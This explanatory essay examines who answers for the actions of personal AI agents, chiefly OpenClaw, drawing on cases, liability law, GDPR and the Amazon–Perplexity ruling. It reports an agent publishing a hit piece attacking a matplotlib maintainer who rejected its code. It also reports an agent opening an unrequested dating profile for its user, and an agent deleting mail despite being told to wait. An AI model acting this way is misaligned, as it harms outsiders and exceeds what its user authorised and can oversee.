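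Users mostly have to undo an agent's work across devices and services by hand. Suppose an agent moves a dinner to Friday by changing the calendar on the laptop, texting the guests and rebooking the restaurant. If the user meant the following Friday, they can correct the calendar in seconds, but the guests need another message and the original table may be gone. Synced folders are worse, because a deletion on one machine can spread to the others before anyone notices.

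Sometimes the quickest way to stop an agent is to cut off its access to an account. Yue couldn't stop hers through the chat, but she could probably have used her phone to revoke its authorization in her Google account. Google would then have refused the deletions even if the agent kept running, though the agent could still have done anything else on the Mac mini.

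## Who answers for what the agent does?

A user whose agent misbehaves can revoke its access or unplug the computer, but the people it writes to or about can't, and they never agreed to deal with it. In two cases from February 2026, outsiders had trouble even finding someone to complain to.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement in response to a task labeled "Good first issue". The account appeared to belong to an OpenClaw agent that used the name MJ Rathbun. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he rejected the code because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in contributions, and because he had written up the task for beginners to learn from.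 Writing it up had taken him longer than making the change would have.

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice, and linked to it from the matplotlib discussion. GitHub's activity records show that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the post appeared eight hours in. The agent later posted an apology, but the original post stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then ran a story that quoted him as saying things he had never written, and later admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations.

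Six days after the attack, the owner came forward anonymously. In an account that Shambaugh reproduces, the owner describes the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The owner gave it very little guidance. When it reported a comment on its code, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence, read literally, means that the owner told the agent what to say, but the owner probably left out a "not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it to act more professionally and left it running.

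The owner also published the agent's SOUL.md, the OpenClaw file that describes its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down if it was right and not to be an asshole. The second instruction, like Summer Yue's instruction to wait, had little effect. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are one man's estimates, and he was the target, but he gives the evidence for each possibility.

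The owner could have prevented the harm most easily, by requiring approval before anything went on the blog. Even if the owner didn't expect the post, they could have taken it down that day. OpenClaw's developers had a smaller part in the harm. In the default SOUL.md, they encouraged agents to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking, and invited them to rewrite the file. The owner doesn't know when some of the combative lines appeared in it, so the agent may have added them. The developers could have made the harness require the owner's approval for changes to that file.

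A model provider could have refused the request to write the post. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites, but the owner switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. GitHub could have required contact details for whoever was behind the account. The published reports don't mention a third-party skill, so there is probably no skill author to blame.

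The owner had followed much of the usual security advice by running the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine and giving it its own accounts. These measures protected the owner's private data but not Shambaugh, because the agent was supposed to publish blog posts.

### The dating profiles on MoltMatch

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, the social network for agents, and other platforms. According to an AFP report in The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), the agent also created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening candidates. Luo was looking for love but had not asked the agent to help, and he said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically". He had no matches by the time of the report.

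Luo hadn't asked for a dating profile, but his instruction mentioned "other platforms", which is broad, and the agent arguably followed it by joining a dating site for agents. He could have named the sites he wanted. The harness could also have required his approval before opening an account in his name. A prompt would have been useful there because people rarely open accounts and the decision is easy to understand. The model provider had little reason to refuse, since a flattering profile of a willing user looks harmless.

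The site was probably in the best position to prevent this. It could have sent Luo a message and kept the profile hidden until he confirmed it, as many websites do with a new email address. This would have worked whichever harness or model he used.

June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, suffered the worse harm on MoltMatch. A profile under the name "June Wu" used her photos and was the site's third "most wanted", with nine matches. Chong had no agent and didn't use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake account on X that used her pictures. If so, this was ordinary impersonation by a human, which a check on photos or identity might have prevented but a better-behaved agent would not have.

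Chong wanted the profile removed. AFP asked X, the site and the company behind it, Nectar AI, for comment but received no reply. So even when a company runs the platform, a victim may not get an answer.

### No operator, no log and no warranty

When an agent on a hosted service harasses someone, the victim can normally complain to the company that runs it. The company can check its records, identify the customer and close the account. When the agent runs on its owner's device, these jobs fall to the owner, who may also have the most reason to hide what happened.

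Shambaugh had to ask everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. OpenClaw's foundation doesn't run its users' agents, so it had no customer record to consult and no account to close. The transcripts that would show who decided what were presumably on the owner's machine. Without them, Shambaugh had to rely on clues such as apostrophes. The agent's posts used straight ones, while the owner's post used curly ones, which suggested that the owner had written it separately in a word processor.

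OpenClaw's MIT license adds a legal obstacle by supplying the software without warranty and disclaiming the developers' liability for damage. Such terms are standard for free software, and few volunteers would publish code without them. But a license is mainly an arrangement between the developers and the people who use or copy the software. Shambaugh never accepted it, so it isn't an obvious defense against a claim from him. He would have difficulty showing that the developers owed him a duty of care and that their carelessness caused the post, when the owner had made so many of the choices in between.

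Jin and colleagues list traceability among the open challenges for OpenClaw, alongside security, privacy and ethics. Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their ownership traceable and hold operators liable, and he wants platforms to be obliged to enforce them. The simplest version might work like a car's license plate. GitHub would publicly label an agent's account and privately keep a verified contact for its owner. A determined harasser could give false details, and open-source contributors would lose some of the anonymity they value. But the rule would make careless owners traceable without requiring any change to OpenClaw.

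### The argument that the user is the operator

Much of this difficulty concerns finding the responsible person, who may quite clearly be the user. The user installs the agent, chooses the model, gives it accounts, benefits from its work and can switch it off. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) argues that the blame belongs to the human because an AI system, like a typewriter, can't take responsibility for anything.

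A dog might be a better comparison for the agent than a typewriter, because a typewriter doesn't choose the words. An owner can't predict everything a dog will do, but the law often makes the owner pay when it bites someone, partly because the owner chose to keep it and can put it on a lead.

A comment posted from MJ Rathbun's account argued the other side, saying that a boss can discipline or dismiss a subordinate, but an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This is wrong, because an operator can also shut the agent down. MJ Rathbun's account went quiet after Shambaugh asked its operator to do so. The comment also argued that guidance given after the event can't prevent it. That is true, but it counts against an operator who gave so little guidance beforehand.

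David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, asked in the AFP report whether an agent misbehaves because of bad design or because its user told it to. An outsider usually can't find out, so it seems fairer for the user to answer to the outsider first and then seek a contribution from anyone else at fault. California has moved partly in this direction. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else shares the blame.

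Responsibility depends a great deal on what the user could have foreseen. MJ Rathbun's owner had told an agent with a combative personality to blog often and answer critics without asking first, so a public quarrel was foreseeable. Luo's surprise is easier to excuse. A newcomer who accepts all the defaults in version 2.0 may know even less about what could happen, and the MIT license makes it hard for that person to recover anything from the developers. The case for cautious defaults is stronger if users are to carry most of the responsibility.

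Liability is also a weak deterrent when victims can't find the owner. Suppose an agent causes $20,000 of harm and victims identify the owner in one case out of ten. The owner's expected bill is $2,000, so a purely selfish owner has no reason to spend more than that to prevent a $20,000 loss. Courts could in theory award ten times the damages in the cases they see, but few home users could pay that much. Making owners easier to trace would probably deter harm better.

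### Other people's messages under data protection law

Agents also affect people who never notice them. When an agent reads a mailbox, it processes personal data about everyone who has written to the user. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts a private person's "purely personal or household activity", and UK law has the same exception.

The search for the iPad receipt would probably fall under the GDPR's exception for personal or household activity. If so, the brother couldn't use the GDPR to make the user delete his message or explain where it had gone. Steinberger's analysis of his friends' WhatsApp messages would probably have been exempt for the same reason. The exception doesn't cover companies that supply the means of processing the data, so a model provider still has its own duties when the message reaches it. To hold the provider to those duties, the brother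 would first have to learn which provider received his message.

The EU's highest court has interpreted the exception narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that a Swedish woman who wrote about her church colleagues on a public web page was not engaged in a purely personal activity, because anyone could read the page. In *Ryneš* (2014), it reached a similar conclusion about a home security camera that also filmed the street. Both decisions applied the law that preceded the GDPR, but the exception's wording has hardly changed.

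On this reasoning, owners fall outside the exception if their agent publishes a post about a named stranger or handles customers' emails for a business, however small. They then need a lawful reason to process the data, and must tell the people it concerns and respond when those people ask for a copy or for deletion. A freelancer who connects a mailbox containing both family and client messages may take on these duties without realizing it. Courts do not seem to have ruled on a personal agent yet, so it is uncertain exactly where the exception ends.

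### What governments and employers have done

China has restricted OpenClaw more than any other country, but only within the state sector. In March 2026 the authorities moved to keep it out of government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing the risk of leaks and unauthorized deletion. At about the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centers announced support for companies building on it. The two policies are compatible, since a government can support an agent industry while keeping agents away from its own files.

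Elsewhere, officials have mostly given advice. The Dutch data protection authority has warned about OpenClaw, and the British, Australian and Singaporean agencies mentioned earlier have published guidance on agents or the attacks they face. This advice may prevent some accidents, but it is addressed to people who run or build agents and gives someone like Chong no remedy.

The EU has binding rules, though many of them apply to businesses. The duties its AI Act places on users don't apply to people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Whoever supplies the system must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The user in the iPad example therefore wouldn't break the Act by letting the agent answer the brother without telling him it was an AI.

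The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A person harmed by a defect won't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the directive leaves out free software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably covers OpenClaw as the foundation distributes it. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw would not be exempt. The directive would have helped neither Shambaugh nor Chong much, because it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for damage to reputation or privacy alone.

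Employers can act faster than legislators, and Lin noted that bans on agents like OpenClaw are already common. Employers have good reason to be stricter than households, because they must answer to customers for what staff do with customer data and can't rely on the household exception. The bans may not last, though. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing its own OpenClaw-based desktop.

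A ban on installing the program also fails to stop an employee who runs it at home and connects a work account. Employers can control which outside programs may connect to company mail and files. This lets them enforce the ban without finding the agent, although an agent that works through the employee's signed-in browser could still get around it.

### Whether a website can refuse an agent

Websites have a similar problem, and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the main test of what they can do about it. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that the company's AI products could not enter its store. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge found the case close but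 granted an injunction against Perplexity. An appeals court suspended the injunction and then, on August 4, set it aside.

The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026), writing for the court, explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity under either law. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

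The ruling supports the view that the user is the operator, and it fits OpenClaw even better than Comet because OpenClaw's harness also runs on the user's own device. But the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, including under tort, the law of civil wrongs. The CFAA also requires intentional access. If an agent breaks into a system its user never mentioned, then by the court's reasoning the user may have accessed that system without intending to. Laws based on carelessness would fit such cases better.

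#### How a provider changes the answer

Courts may treat a provider-run agent differently. The court did not decide what would happen if a company controlled an assistant so closely that the company itself entered the website's servers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. When one of OpenAI's dots opens a shop's website, the connection presumably comes from OpenAI's cloud. Running the agent there keeps it off the user's laptop if it is hijacked, but may expose the provider to more legal risk.

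A provider also gives people like Shambaugh someone to complain to, and it can pay damages that a student could not. But it can ignore or refuse a complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, Meta's personal agent, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20.

#### From hacking law to contract

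The appeals court noted that its decision didn't prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract and accuses Perplexity of having misled the appeals court. The message that Muse's users now see also relies on contract, telling them that an unauthorized agent breaches conditions they have agreed to.

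Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment details, which go into secure storage. Identification was also central to Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Comet. A browser normally sends each website a short line of text describing itself. Perplexity chose not to identify the agent in that line, and doing so would have let Amazon block it.

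EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, welcomed the ruling that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. EFF's position is attractive for a task like comparing prices, which the customer could do by hand and which Amazon may oppose only because it dislikes losing control of the page. Amazon says agents bypass its personalized recommendations, and it sells its own AI agents. The court found Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. The gym that lost control of its waitlist had a better reason to refuse agents, because the agent's actions harmed another customer. A rule could respect the interests of both users and sites by letting sites require agents to identify themselves, but making sites justify blocking an agent that does only what its user could do.

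None of these tools works well against OpenClaw, because there is no company to ask for its removal. To stop a home-built shopping agent that uses its owner's browser, Amazon would have to detect it from its behavior and then act against one of its own customers, most likely by closing the account.
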